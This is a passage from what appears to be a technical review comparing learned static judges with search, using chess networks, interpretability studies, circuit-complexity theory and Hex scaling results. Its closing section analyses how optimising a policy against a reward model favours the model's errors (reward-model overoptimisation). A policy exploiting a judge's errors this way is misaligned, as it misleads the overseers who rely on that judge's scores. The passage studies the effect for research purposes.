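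The new network had a rating of 2374 and solved 93.5 per cent of the ChessBench puzzles when it played its policy output's first choice. Its rating rose to 2466 and its puzzle score to 97.2 per cent when the program scored each legal move with the value output. In the same test, ChessBench's largest network solved 94.2 per cent of the puzzles, while Ruoss and colleagues had reported 95.4, so differences of about one percentage point between the two papers may come from the set-up.

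A rating of 2466 is 245 points below ChessBench's reference judge and 392 below Leela with 400 simulations, so in a hundred games the new network would be expected to score about 20 points against the first and 9 against the second. These figures are approximate because the players did not all meet in one tournament. The new network learned from Leela's search, so its rating does not show that Stockfish's search has become easier to imitate. The rating is also only 48 points above the 2418 that Leela's earlier value network reached in 2024, and it has a margin of error of 36 points.

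The design of the network matters, though. An older convolutional network of about the same size, from Leela's developers, rated 2168 by value, almost 300 points below the new one. But when Monroe and colleagues ran both networks inside Leela's full search, the new one was only 105 to 112 Elo stronger. Ratings from different tournaments are hard to compare, but the smaller gap is what one would expect if the search was already correcting many of the older network's mistakes.

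Badanin (2026, *CHSM8*) reviewed recent systems in October 2026 and reported that engines with deep search remain far stronger than any network without it.

### Accuracy falls as the winning line gets longer

An average over all positions doesn't show where the errors are. Miłosz and colleagues tested the policy output of Leela's released Chessformer network on forced mates, in which one side can deliver checkmate within a known number of moves whatever the other side does. They used 20,000 positions for each length from one to four moves and 4,465 for mates in five. A position counted as solved only if every move the network chose preserved the forced mate.

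| Mate in | Solved | Estimated accuracy on the first move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 98.8% | 98.9% |
| 3 | 92.6% | 93.7% |
| 4 | 77.2% | 83.3% |
| 5 | 58.0% | 75.2% |

A longer mate gives the network more chances to go wrong, so its success rate would fall even if every move were equally hard to find. The last column is a rough attempt to remove that effect. After a correct first move and a reply, a mate in five becomes a mate in four. If the network solves 77.2 per cent of those, it must find the first move of a mate in five about 58.0 / 77.2, or 75.2 per cent, of the time. This assumes that these mates in four are as hard as those in the test set, which may not be true. But the estimates fall with each extra move, so the first move itself seems to get harder to find as the mate gets longer.

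The network's accuracy falls similarly on harder puzzles. It solved 93.9 per cent of 100,000 randomly chosen puzzles, but only 60.0 per cent of those rated 2400 or more on Lichess. These ratings measure how hard humans find a puzzle, so they are only a loose guide to how much search the puzzle needs.

The value output often missed the same wins. Miłosz and colleagues looked at positions the network got wrong at first and right after further training. Before that training, the median difference between its estimated chances of winning and losing was 0.02, where 0 means equal chances and 1 means a certain win. Someone relying on the value output would have had little reason to look further.

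### Solving more puzzles and losing more games

Puzzle accuracy is easy to measure and appears to rise with playing strength in the ChessBench results, but a network can solve puzzles well even after its play has weakened. After 2,000 training steps, the copy that Miłosz and colleagues trained only on puzzles solved 96.8 per cent of ordinary puzzles and 68.0 per cent of the hardest, none of which were in its training set, but its rating had fallen by 258 points. In 1,000 games against the original network, it won 169, drew 101 and lost 730.

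They attribute the loss to covariate shift, because the training positions came from a fixed collection and not from the network's own games. The nature of puzzles may also matter, since they nearly always contain a strong move to find. Most positions in a real game have no such move, and the player has to defend or slowly improve the position. A network trained only on puzzles has few examples of such positions to learn from.

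Among the versions that the researchers trained by self-play, better puzzle solving also did not always mean stronger play. Some received a bonus for spreading their probability over many moves. One of these solved 94.9 per cent of puzzles, the most of any self-play version, but was no stronger in play than the original network. With a much larger bonus, a network still solved 83.1 per cent of a set of 10,000 puzzles but lost 933 of its 1,000 games against the original.

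Puzzle scores can also hide differences in strength between systems. The 270-million-parameter ChessBench network solved 95.4 per cent of puzzles, against 95.6 per cent for AlphaZero with search, but its tournament rating was 171 points lower. Similarly, developers who check a learned judge only on selected hard cases could miss a decline in its ordinary judgments.

### Positions unlike the training data

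Ordinary test positions resemble the training data because both come from human games on the same site. To see how a network handles less familiar positions, Mészáros and colleagues removed from ChessBench every position that could arise only after a pawn had promoted, such as one with three white queens or two white bishops on squares of the same colour. These made up less than half a per cent of the total. The researchers then tested the network on such positions and on stranger ones, and let it choose any move, legal or not.

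| Positions | Legal moves | Same first choice as Stockfish 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Puzzles with promoted pieces | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| More pieces of one type than usual | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Two bishops on the same colour | 97.6% | 30.6% |
| Fischer random starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Artificial boards with 3 to 15 white knights | 90.2% | 2.0% |

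In unfamiliar positions, the network chose legal moves far more reliably than good ones. On the boards crowded with knights, 90% of its moves were legal, but only 2% were Stockfish's first choice.

Some of the other low figures exaggerate the decline. A starting position has many reasonable moves, so two good players will often choose differently. With three queens on the board, several moves may win. Puzzles are a fairer test because they normally have only one good move. On puzzles, the network's agreement with Stockfish fell by less than three points.

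The loss was larger in whole games. Mészáros and colleagues entered the network in tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish. It rated 115 points above the level 2 version at standard chess but 124 points below it at Fischer random chess, which shuffles the starting pieces. Relative to the average of all five engines, its rating fell by about 240 points from standard to Fischer random chess. Full-strength Stockfish had played the first ten moves for both sides in these games, so the network's trouble was not confined to the starting position.

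The network also played Horde, in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of them. Although the network had never seen this game, 96 per cent of its moves were legal. It won 107 of its 500 games but finished last, behind the weakest engine. It did better as Black, whose goal is to capture everything, than as White.

This network was much weaker than the best ones. It learned only from best-move labels, and even at standard chess it finished below Stockfish's level 3 out of 20. A stronger network might adapt better, although the smallest ChessBench network also did much worse at Fischer random chess on Lichess. The measured drop in strength also depends on the opponents. On Lichess, the network of Mészáros and colleagues played humans as well as programs and was rated 1571 at Fischer random chess and 1550 at standard chess. The researchers suggest that humans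 are handicapped in the same way because they also rely on familiar openings and patterns, while Stockfish searches for the best move from any starting position.

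## Does a network with static input look ahead internally?

Playing strength can't show whether a network without search works out later moves inside its layers, because learned patterns could lead to the same choices. Researchers have therefore examined the internal activity of Leela's policy network. In many tactical positions, the network represents moves several plies ahead and uses them to choose its next move. There is much less evidence that it compares continuations as a search does. The winning move sometimes appears in an intermediate layer, but the network then outputs a different one.

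### Testing what a network uses

The network in most of these studies is a transformer, the design also used for language models, with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. For each of the 64 squares it keeps a list of 768 numbers, called activations, and each layer updates all the lists. Components called attention heads carry information from one square's list to another's. After the last layer, a move's score depends only on the lists for the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands. Jenner and colleagues guessed from this that the network might store information about later moves in the lists for the squares where those moves would end.

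In one of their puzzles, White puts a knight on g6, Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook then moves to h4 with checkmate. If the network chooses the knight move because of the mate, its activations on h4 should affect that choice. Activation patching tests this:

1. Run the network on the original position and record the probability, p, of the correct move.
2. Run it on a corrupted position, changed slightly so that the move no longer works.
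3. Run it on the original position again, but replace one square's activations in one layer with those from the corrupted run.
4. Measure how far the log odds of the correct move, log(p / (1 − p)), have fallen.

A large fall means that the later layers needed the information stored on that square. A fall of 1.88 in the log odds, for example, lowers a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent.

The result depends on how the position is corrupted. A new black pawn guarding g6 would spoil the sacrifice for an obvious reason, and patching would then mostly pick up simple pattern detection. Jenner and colleagues therefore generated many small changes, such as adding or removing a pawn, and kept those that made Leela abandon the best move but hardly affected a much weaker network with 390,000 parameters.

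A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict something from a network's activations. A linear probe uses a weighted sum of them. Jenner and colleagues used a related form that compares pairs of squares. To predict where the player's follow-up move will land, it gives each square y a score:

score(y) = (U × activations on y) · (V × activations where the first move lands) + constant

Training sets the matrices U and V, and the probe predicts the square with the highest score. Since a probe might learn the answer largely by itself, the researchers also trained one on a copy of Leela with random weights.

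An accurate probe shows that the information is present, but the network might not use it. For the same reason, *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) argues that claims about planning in language models need causal evidence, which patching can supply.

### Later moves affect the present choice

Patching the follow-up move's landing square in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average. Among the 61 squares other than that one, the first move's landing square and the square the researchers had altered, the largest effect averaged only 0.55. The altered square mattered most in early layers, and the first move's landing square mattered most in the last layers.

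One attention head seems to carry information from the follow-up move's square back to the first move's square. A head has 4,096 weights, one for each ordered pair of squares. Zeroing the weight for that pair lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, a larger effect than zeroing the other 4,095 weights together.

Other heads each connect squares that one type of piece can move between. In puzzles with longer solutions, Jenner and colleagues blocked these heads from carrying information about what the piece would attack after the follow-up. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of cases. Blocking the heads for other types of piece had little effect.

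These causal results give more weight to the probe's 92 per cent accuracy. The probe trained on the random network reached only 15 per cent.

### How the choice of positions limits the claim

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500. They kept a puzzle only if the weak network gave each of the player's correct moves a probability of at most 10 per cent, Leela gave each at least 50 per cent, and the opponent's reply was fairly obvious.

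This selection is reasonable for showing that look-ahead exists, because it removes positions that simple patterns can solve. But it doesn't show how often Leela looks ahead in an ordinary game. The 92 per cent applies to hard puzzles that Leela had already solved and that have one clear line, so it is weak evidence about quiet positions or those where several plans are equally good.

The selection also favoured sacrifices. The opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually to capture the piece there, in 83 per cent of the chosen puzzles, compared with 47 per cent before filtering. The effects were generally much weaker in the remaining puzzles, where the single weight in the attention head mattered less than the other 4,095 combined.

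Cruz sorted puzzles by which moves landed on the same square and found that the effect of a later move by the player varied widely. The effect was strongest when the opponent had just captured the player's piece and the player then moved elsewhere, and weakest when the player moved to the square of the opponent's reply, as in a recapture. Some heads also mattered more when the line ended in checkmate, and others when it didn't.

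A search program applies the same procedure to all these lines, whereas the network seems to have routines for particular tactical patterns. Cruz points out that the same patterns mattered at different distances from the current move, which suggests that the network can reuse a routine along a longer line.

The finding that Leela processes information "up to seven moves ahead" is also weaker than it sounds. Cruz counts each side's moves separately, starting with the current one, so the seventh move is the player's fourth, six plies ahead. Patching that move's square had a small effect, and the probe predicted the move only slightly better than a probe of a random network did. The evidence for the player's third move, four plies ahead, is stronger, though it too varies by puzzle type.

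### Does the network search?

Following one promising line is look-ahead, but a search also has to compare that line with others. Jenner and colleagues did not test for such comparison. Cruz looked for puzzles in which Leela gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30 per cent, and gave a fairly high probability to one continuation after either move. Only about 600 of four million puzzles met all his conditions.

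Corrupting the landing square of one line's follow-up often raised the probability of the other line's first move. One would expect this if the network weighed each move partly by what came after it. The effects were smaller than in puzzles with one line, and each group for which Cruz published results contained 36 to 111 puzzles.

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin et al., 2026) studies BT4, a newer and stronger Leela network. For each part of each layer, the researchers trained a substitute that reproduces the part's output from a small number of active features. Many features have a recognisable meaning, such as "an opposing rook defends this square". The researchers then removed features one at a time to find the 100 that most affected the probability of a given move.

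For the network's top two moves, these sets had an average overlap of 7 per cent (shared features divided by all features in either set), so two sets of 100 features would share about 13. When the network strongly favoured one move, the overlap was below 2 per cent. BT4 therefore seems to assess candidate moves largely in parallel. But a network that scored each move from unrelated patterns could produce the same result, so low overlap alone is not evidence of search.

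There is a larger gap in the evidence about the opponent's replies, which minimax depends on. In both Leela studies, patching the square of the opponent's reply had no comparable effect when that square differed from the player's own. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies in their puzzles may have been too obvious, or that hiding the opponent's best reply doesn't make the first move look worse. Cruz's probes could predict the replies, so the information is present. But neither study shows that the network compares several replies and picks the worst one for the player, and Cruz accepts that his results could come from sophisticated pattern matching.

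### Winning moves that the network drops

Jenner and colleagues kept only puzzles that Leela solved, so they could not see what happens to look-ahead when Leela gets a puzzle wrong. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, examined such failures in the same network. They used the logit lens, which switches off every layer after a chosen one and passes the activations straight to the policy output, to find the top-ranked move at each layer. The network's tournament rating was 1082 if it stopped after 11 layers, 1670 after 14 and 2268 after all 15.

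Sandmann and colleagues found 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer ranked the winning move first but the final output did not. The same filters gave 23,601 solved puzzles. Most of the dropped solutions involved a sacrifice, and in 68 per cent of cases the network replaced the winning move with a quiet one. About a fifth were mates in two.

In 63 per cent of these puzzles, the winning move was still ranked first just before the network's last processing step, so it was usually more than a lucky guess by one of the many layers. Patching also showed the same pattern as in solved puzzles, with somewhat smaller effects, and a probe predicted the square of the follow-up move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent for solved puzzles.

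The researchers suspected that a learned preference for safe play was overriding the solution. Using Stockfish's old handwritten measures of king safety and threats, they found that the later layers increasingly favoured cautious moves. When they shifted the activations in a late layer so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 per cent of the 8,648 puzzles.

This supports their explanation, but the shift did more than recover dropped solutions. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the shifted network also solved about a third of those that no layer had solved before, but it failed 129 previously solved puzzles. Puzzles often reward aggression, so a bolder network would be expected to solve some of them anyway. Random shifts helped much less, which suggests that the direction of the shift matters.

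When Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's training search on the dropped puzzles, an average of 93 per cent of its visits went to the winning move, so the training target did not cause the error. Those positions were probably absent from the training data, and caution is usually sensible in the positions that the data did include. Removing the last layer would not fix the problem, because that layer improves play overall, as the ratings show.

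In 97 per cent of the dropped puzzles, Leela's value output rated the position after the winning move above the position after the move its policy output chose. A one-ply search would have revealed that difference.

BT4 can fail to prefer even a mate in one, as in a position that Lin and colleagues examined. White's queen, protected by a bishop on d3, can capture a pawn on h7 with checkmate. This move ends the game, so finding it requires no deeper look-ahead. BT4 gave it a probability of 28.8 per cent and gave a different capture 35.8 per cent. When the researchers made the network register h7 as defended by Black's rook, the probability of the mate fell to 9.3 per cent, so information about defenders was affecting the choice. But removing White's own pawn from g2, which has no part in the mate, raised the probability to 91.7 per cent. Lin and colleagues attribute the low original probability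 to an overestimate of defensive concerns.

### What a fixed number of layers allows

A search program can spend longer on a hard position, but Leela's network passes every position through the same 15 layers, which limits how many dependent steps it can carry out. It might still look ahead more than one ply per layer. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) studies transformers that find paths through graphs (sets of points joined by arrows). It proposes that the network records, for each point, which others lie within a certain number of steps. A layer can merge the records of two points, so a range of four steps can become eight.

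*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) proves that, for any k ≥ 3, a transformer with k layers can be built to look 1 + 2^(k−3) steps ahead for a goal, which is 5 steps with five layers and 129 with ten. The proof covers only whether the goal can be reached, which is easier than choosing the best route, and the input contains the whole graph.

A chess network has to compute later positions itself, and a winning line must succeed against every reply. Leela's network passes 49,152 activations from one layer to the next, too few to store each of the 810,000 positions at the end of a full four-ply search separately, so any internal look-ahead has to be selective.

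A network may also fail to learn everything its layers allow. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu (2026) tested path-finding in a single pass, without training the models on the intermediate steps. Tiny transformers learned strategies of up to three steps, fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five, and GPT-5.4 reached seven with a few examples in its prompt. A strategy learned in training could extend to eight steps in testing. Steps in a graph aren't the same as plies, but the evidence for lookahead in chess also weakens after a few moves, and Leela's accuracy falls as forced mates get longer.

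### Training a network to write out the future

A network can get around the limit by writing down a continuation and revising it over several passes. In *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion*, Ye, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a network called DiffuSearch to predict the next four plies and the positions between them. The whole sequence starts blank. In each of 20 steps, the network predicts all of it, and the program keeps the most probable predictions and blanks the rest. Every part of the sequence can affect every other part, so a predicted later position can change the first move.

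The researchers compared this with other networks of about 7 million parameters, all trained on Stockfish's labels for the same games:

| Method | Elo, 10,000 games | Elo, 100,000 games | Puzzles, 10,000 games | Puzzles, 100,000 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating the best move | 1075 | 1467 | 4.0% | 20.8% |
| Predicting action values | 1294 | 1521 | 12.7% | 24.3% |
| Search with 100 simulations | 1186 | 1469 | 6.9% | 20.7% |
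| DiffuSearch | 1728 | 1995 | 39.5% | 58.5% |

DiffuSearch was far stronger than plain imitation, but its lead in choosing Stockfish's move shrank from 19 to 12 percentage points with the larger training set. Nobody has shown how much of that lead would remain at the scale of ChessBench. ChessBench's 9-million-parameter network solved 88.9 per cent of the same puzzles without predicting a future line.

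The comparison with search is also weaker evidence than it appears. The search relied on a value network trained on the same small dataset, and it stopped improving after about 50 simulations, probably because that network's errors accumulated. Stockfish, which supplied the labels, had a rating of 2689.

Further tests suggest that about nine-tenths of the gain came from learning how moves change the board. With 10,000 games, plain imitation matched Stockfish's move 22.1 per cent of the time. Adding future moves without the positions they led to cut this to 15.1 per cent, while adding both raised it to 41.3 per cent. When the future moves were random but the positions followed correctly from them, the figure was still 39.5 per cent. Strong play in the predicted lines therefore added little, although search normally gets its advantage from finding strong replies.

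DiffuSearch generates a continuation, so it is not strictly a static evaluator, but it also doesn't evaluate several continuations and choose among them. Similarly, a language model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict can carry out more steps than a single pass allows, but it doesn't have to consider alternatives.

### What "cannot look ahead" means for a learned judge

A static judge cannot look ahead in the sense of generating continuations or varying its computation from case to case, but its verdicts can still contain information about later steps. Leela's do, at least in some tactical positions, and language models may have some of this ability too. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* found that larger Qwen-3 models were better at preparing for a word they would produce later. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) found mostly short-range planning. Language models'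 activations sometimes gave a rough idea of the answer before the models had reasoned through a problem, but answers recovered from these activations were less accurate than those the models gave directly.

The chess experiments measured effects on Leela's policy output, while many judges only give a score. Leela's value output is computed from the same layers, so information about later moves is available to it, but these studies did not test whether it uses that information to score the current position.

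An overseer can't tell from a verdict alone whether the judge looked ahead. The network may reach a correct verdict by recognizing a familiar pattern, or find the solution internally and still give a wrong verdict. Patching and probing can help distinguish these cases, but the researchers relied on each puzzle's known solution to know where to look. An overseer judging a business plan or a long proof usually has no such solution, and finding one may require the search that the judge was meant to replace.

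## Why might a gap remain however large the network?

A network may fall short of the search it imitates for four reasons. It may have too few parameters or too little training data. Its labels may contain errors. Its input may omit information the search uses. Or it may have too few sequential steps to compute the answer. More parameters and data can fix the first problem, but they can't supply information missing from the input, and the theory of computation suggests that making up for too few steps would take very large amounts of both.

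### Telling the causes apart

Each cause predicts a different experimental result:

| Possible cause | Experiment | Result that would point to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Too few parameters | Widen the network but keep the same number of layers | Errors fall on training positions as well as new ones |
| Too little data | Add more labelled positions | Errors fall on new positions, having already been low on training positions |
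| Noisy labels | Run the reference search twice on the same positions | The two runs disagree about as often as the network and the search do |
| Missing information | Add the missing facts to the input | Errors fall where those facts matter |
| Too few sequential steps | Add layers or repeated passes but keep the same number of parameters | Errors fall mainly where the verdict depends on a long line |

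Ruoss and colleagues ran versions of several of these experiments. Their networks with 9 and 136 million parameters both have eight layers and differ only in width, so the 234 Elo difference between them came from capacity alone. The larger networks also fitted the training positions better, and none overfitted the full dataset. At least part of the gap therefore came from networks being too small, or not trained well enough, to reproduce the labels they were trained on.

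AlphaZero's networks may have been too small as well. In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) measured how playing strength grows with network size in Connect Four and Pentago. If the same pattern held in chess, shogi and Go, networks up to a hundred times larger would have played better after the same training time. Those games are much bigger, though, so the pattern may not carry over.

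Noisy labels are a less likely explanation. Random errors tend to cancel out in training. If each label is off by about 5 percentage points and the network treats 25 positions alike, the average of their labels is off by only about 1 point. The reference judge also relies on its own noisy evaluations when it plays, so noise alone can't easily explain why it beats the network. When Ruoss and colleagues gave Stockfish ten times as long to produce each label, the network's agreement with labels of the same kind rose only from 62.2 to 63.0 per cent. This test isn't conclusive, because a longer search also takes in more distant moves, which may be harder to predict. A consistent bias in the labels would not cancel out, but the network would learn it from the reference, so both would make the same mistake.

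No amount of training can remove errors caused by information missing from a network's input. The ChessBench networks are not given earlier moves, so they must assign an otherwise winning position the same value whether or not repetition has made it a draw. This has little effect in chess, but a judge that sees only the final version of a long piece of work may be missing much more.

The evidence on sequential steps is mixed. In ChessBench, adding layers stopped helping at about 16, but the deeper networks were also narrower. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) cites a clearer comparison from simulated robot control, in which a network with eight layers of width 256 outperformed one with four layers of width 4,096 on a humanoid task. If the number of weights in a layer grows with the square of its width, the shallower network had over a hundred times as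 many weights. Depth can also affect how easily a network trains, so this result does not isolate the effect of the number of steps.

### How hard is chess in general?

Complexity theory studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. Ordinary chess has only one size, so theorists generalise it to an n × n board with more pieces. Fraenkel and Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that deciding who wins on such boards is EXPTIME-complete, according to *Complexity of Large Variants*, a web page about chess variants. EXPTIME is the class of problems a computer can solve in time 2^p(n), where p(n) is a polynomial such as n² or n³. A problem is complete for the class if it is in the class and every other problem in the class can be efficiently converted into it. Any method that is correct on every board must therefore take exponential time in the worst case, and the proof of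 this does not rely on an unproven assumption.

Their version of the game has no rule that declares a draw after a set number of moves without a capture or pawn move. With such a rule, a program needs only polynomial memory, but nobody knows a polynomial-time method.

Fraenkel later pointed out that even a moderate-sized game of Nim has more possible moves than chess but a very easy winning strategy. The number of possible games therefore doesn't explain why chess is hard. He raised the possibility that ordinary chess also has an easy strategy that nobody has found.

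The 1981 result also applies to search programs. Stockfish can't play perfectly on every n × n board in a reasonable time either, so the result helps explain why both judges make mistakes, but not why the network makes more. To explain that difference, we have to ask whether a network can reproduce the verdict of a search that does finish in a reasonable time.

### Shallow circuits and deep trees

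A logical circuit passes ones and zeros through gates. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate if at least one is, and a majority gate if more than half are. A NOT gate reverses its input. The depth of a circuit is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. It measures how many steps must happen one after another, however many gates operate side by side.

TC0 is the class of problems that threshold circuits can solve when their depth stays fixed and their number of gates grows at most polynomially with the length of the input. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proved that transformers with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC0, provided the precision of their numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length.

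*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) explains the idea behind such proofs. An attention head averages information from all the input tokens, and threshold gates such as majority gates can do this in a fixed number of steps. A circuit of fixed depth can therefore replace each layer, and joining a fixed number of these circuits gives another circuit of fixed depth.

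A game tree can also be written as a circuit. Suppose each line ends in a 1 if White wins and a 0 otherwise. When White is to move, one winning continuation is enough, so the position acts as an OR gate. When Black is to move, every continuation must win for White, so the position acts as an AND gate. Each further ply adds a level of gates.

A shallow network could evaluate the tree by checking every complete plan for White in parallel. If both players always have two moves to choose from, White has 2 plans for one turn, 8 for two turns, 128 for three and 32,768 for four, although the four-turn tree ends in only 256 positions. Other shallow circuits can use fewer gates, but nobody has found a way to keep the number of gates polynomial for every such tree. Liu and colleagues describe this as a common trade-off, in which a network with fewer layers may need to be exponentially wider and would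 then need an exponentially large training set.

The formal argument uses the class P, which contains the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time. One is the circuit value problem, in which the input describes a circuit and the task is to work out its output. This problem is P-complete, so if TC0 circuits could solve every case of it, they could solve every problem in P. Most theorists believe they can't, but as Kolaitis and Sengupta point out, nobody has proved that TC0 and P are different.

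This is relevant to chess because different orders of moves often lead to the same position. If a program stores that position only once, its tree becomes a general circuit in which one gate feeds several others. For trees without such sharing, the limit depends on the stronger assumption that TC0 is smaller than the class of problems solvable by circuits of logarithmic depth with two-input gates. *Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers* (2026), which studies deep trees of prerequisites, also treats the limits of general TC0 circuits as an open question.

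Under assumptions of this kind, Merrill and Sabharwal list several problems that fixed-depth transformers can't solve exactly for all inputs. These include systems of linear equations, planning, and checking whether a set of if-then rules is consistent. When checking rules, one conclusion can trigger another rule, so the number of dependent steps can grow with the number of rules.

### Does this apply to a real judge?

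These theorems describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, but a ChessBench action-value network always works with a sequence of 79 tokens. Merrill and Sabharwal say that their results don't rule out a practical transformer solving hard problems when the input is short. In principle, a table could list the correct value of every position on an 8 × 8 board, as tablebases do for some endgames, and looking up a value would take no search. Such a table would be far too large to build, but because it could exist, no theorem about growing boards can prove that the gap in ordinary chess is permanent.

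The theorems also concern the worst case. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a shallow method may handle most cases that arise in practice, or approximate the answer well enough. But they constructed decision problems in which even an approximately optimal policy requires many sequential steps. Because they designed these problems for a proof, it is unclear how often similar ones arise in real games.

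A transformer can also take more steps by writing intermediate tokens and reading them back. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows that this lets transformers of fixed depth solve problems that they probably can't solve in a single pass. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, if the number of intermediate tokens grows only with the logarithm of the input length, the transformer is still limited to TC0. If it can grow polynomially, an idealised transformer can solve exactly the problems in P.

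Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, suggest that many sequential reasoning problems may need a number of reasoning tokens proportional to input length. For an input of 1,000 tokens, that could mean about 1,000 reasoning tokens, compared with about ten if the number grew logarithmically. They also caution that their proofs show what some transformer could do, not what training would produce. A language-model judge that reasons before ruling can therefore have enough reasoning tokens and still use them badly.

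A looped transformer adds steps by running the same layers repeatedly, without writing text. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites a result that such a network can reproduce any deterministic computation done with intermediate tokens, using the same number of passes.

Repeated passes do not always help, however. Liu and colleagues prove that a diffusion model, which refines a noisy answer over many passes, stays within TC0 even with unlimited passes if the network it runs at each pass is in TC0. The proof assumes that the network has learned its training objective well and that the answer does not grow more complex with the problem. The second assumption may not hold for DiffuSearch, the chess network that predicts future moves by diffusion, because its output sequence could be made longer for harder positions. The result therefore does not settle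 how much DiffuSearch's repeated passes can add.

### Trading training for search in Hex

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how far training can replace search. He trained AlphaZero-style programs to play Hex and varied how much they searched before each move. On a 9 × 9 board, a program trained with ten times as much computation needed only about a fifteenth as much at play time to play equally well.

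He measured this for searches of 1 to 512 nodes. A node is one position in the search tree, and a one-node search relies on the network alone. At that rate, a program that searches 512 nodes could do without search after about 200 times as much training. Beyond that point there is no search left to remove, so more training can only make the network stronger.

Search takes little compute for a single move because it only has to deal with the position on the board, while training has to improve the network across all the positions it might be given. But developers train the network once and run search at every move, so more training can still take less compute overall if they use the network often enough.

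The result is evidence against a strict limit on what a network can learn from search, at least in small games. Within the range Jones tested, programs gained about 500 Elo for each tenfold increase in training computation, and *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes that this rate was the same on boards of different sizes.

The exchange rate compares a highly trained network playing alone with a less trained network that searches, so matching that search doesn't close the gap. If the highly trained network also searches, it will usually become stronger still, and the reference judge will again be better than the network alone. Playing strength is also an average over many games, so a network can match a search overall while making different mistakes.

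*Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) reanalysed Jones's results for a network trained with 64-node searches and then tested with searches of different sizes. The training was the same each time, so all the differences in strength came from search at play time. A smooth curve fitted to some of the results accurately predicted the effect of more search. Liu and colleagues also present Hex data from a 2023 report by Villalobos and Atkinson. More search improved play at every level of training tested, and only programs that searched at play time reached perfect play, though more training might have achieved the same. None of these papers gives an exchange rate for chess.

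### What an average can hide

A larger judge can agree with the reference much more often overall and still be wrong on the cases that need the most steps. Suppose that in one position in 1,000, the correct verdict depends on a line of moves too long for the network to compute. Suppose also that widening the network raises its agreement on the other positions from 80 to 99 per cent but leaves it wrong on these. Overall agreement then rises from 79.9 to 98.9 per cent, while the share of errors that come from the long lines rises from 0.5 to about 9 per cent. At that rate, ChessBench's test set for best moves, which has 62,561 positions, would contain about 63 such positions.

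Leela's network almost never misses a mate in one but often misses the first move of a mate in five. Too few sequential steps in the network could explain the decline, but so could a shortage of long mates in the training data. To separate these explanations, researchers could sort test positions by how deep the reference search had to go before its evaluation stopped changing, then compare wider networks with deeper ones. If extra width helped only on positions that needed a shallow search, while extra depth also helped on those that needed a deep one, too few steps would be the more likely cause.

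If a judge of proofs or code has the same weakness, it will tend to miss faults that can be found only by following a long chain of dependencies. Such faults may be rare in a random sample of work, so missing them would barely lower the judge's average agreement with experts. Training a larger judge on more examples could raise that average while leaving most of these faults undetected.

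## What happens when a system is optimised against the learned judge?

A test set shows how often a judge is wrong about work collected beforehand. When another system picks its outputs to score well with that judge, it favours the ones the judge overrates, so the judge does worse than it did on the test. In the first section's small chess tree, for example, a player who follows the material count chooses the queen's capture, the move that the count overrates.

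Developers optimise language models against learned judges in two main ways. In best-of-n sampling, the model produces n outputs and developers keep the one the judge scores highest. In reinforcement learning, they adjust the model's weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The model that produces the outputs is called the policy, and a judge trained to score them is called a reward model.

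### How selection favours the judge's errors

Suppose each candidate has a true value V, and the judge's score adds an error E:

score = V + E

Let V and E be independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. This judge ranks two random candidates correctly 75 per cent of the time. Its errors on random candidates average zero, so an ordinary test would show no bias.

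Variances of independent quantities add, so the score has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 1.77. The best of 16 candidates by judged score therefore has an expected score of 1.77 × 1.41, or about 2.5. To find how much of that is real, one can use a formula that Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, derive for a given score s:

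expected V = mean of V + (s − mean of V − mean of E) × variance of V / (variance of V + variance of E)

Here the fraction is one half, so the winner's true value averages 1.25 and the other 1.25 of its score is error. The winner is still better than a random candidate, which is worth 0 on average, but a perfect judge would pick one worth 1.77 on average. If the program picks from 1,000 candidates instead of 16, the winner's expected score rises to about 4.6, and 2.3 of that is error. If the standard deviation of the judge's errors is cut to 0.5, error makes up only a fifth of the winning score.

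### Rare and correlated errors

With normally distributed, independent errors, a higher score always means a higher expected value, so choosing from more candidates never makes the result worse on average. Rare large errors can make it worse. Suppose a judge is exactly right about 999 candidates in 1,000 and overrates the remaining one by 10 points, whatever its quality. The judge's top choice from 16 candidates is then worth about 1.7 on average, and its top choice from 100 about 2.3, but its top choice from 1,000 is worth only about 1.4. A group of 1,000 has a 63 per cent chance of including at least one overrated candidate, in which case the judge almost certainly picks an overrated one. A test on 500 random candidates would have a 61 per cent chance of including no overrated candidates.

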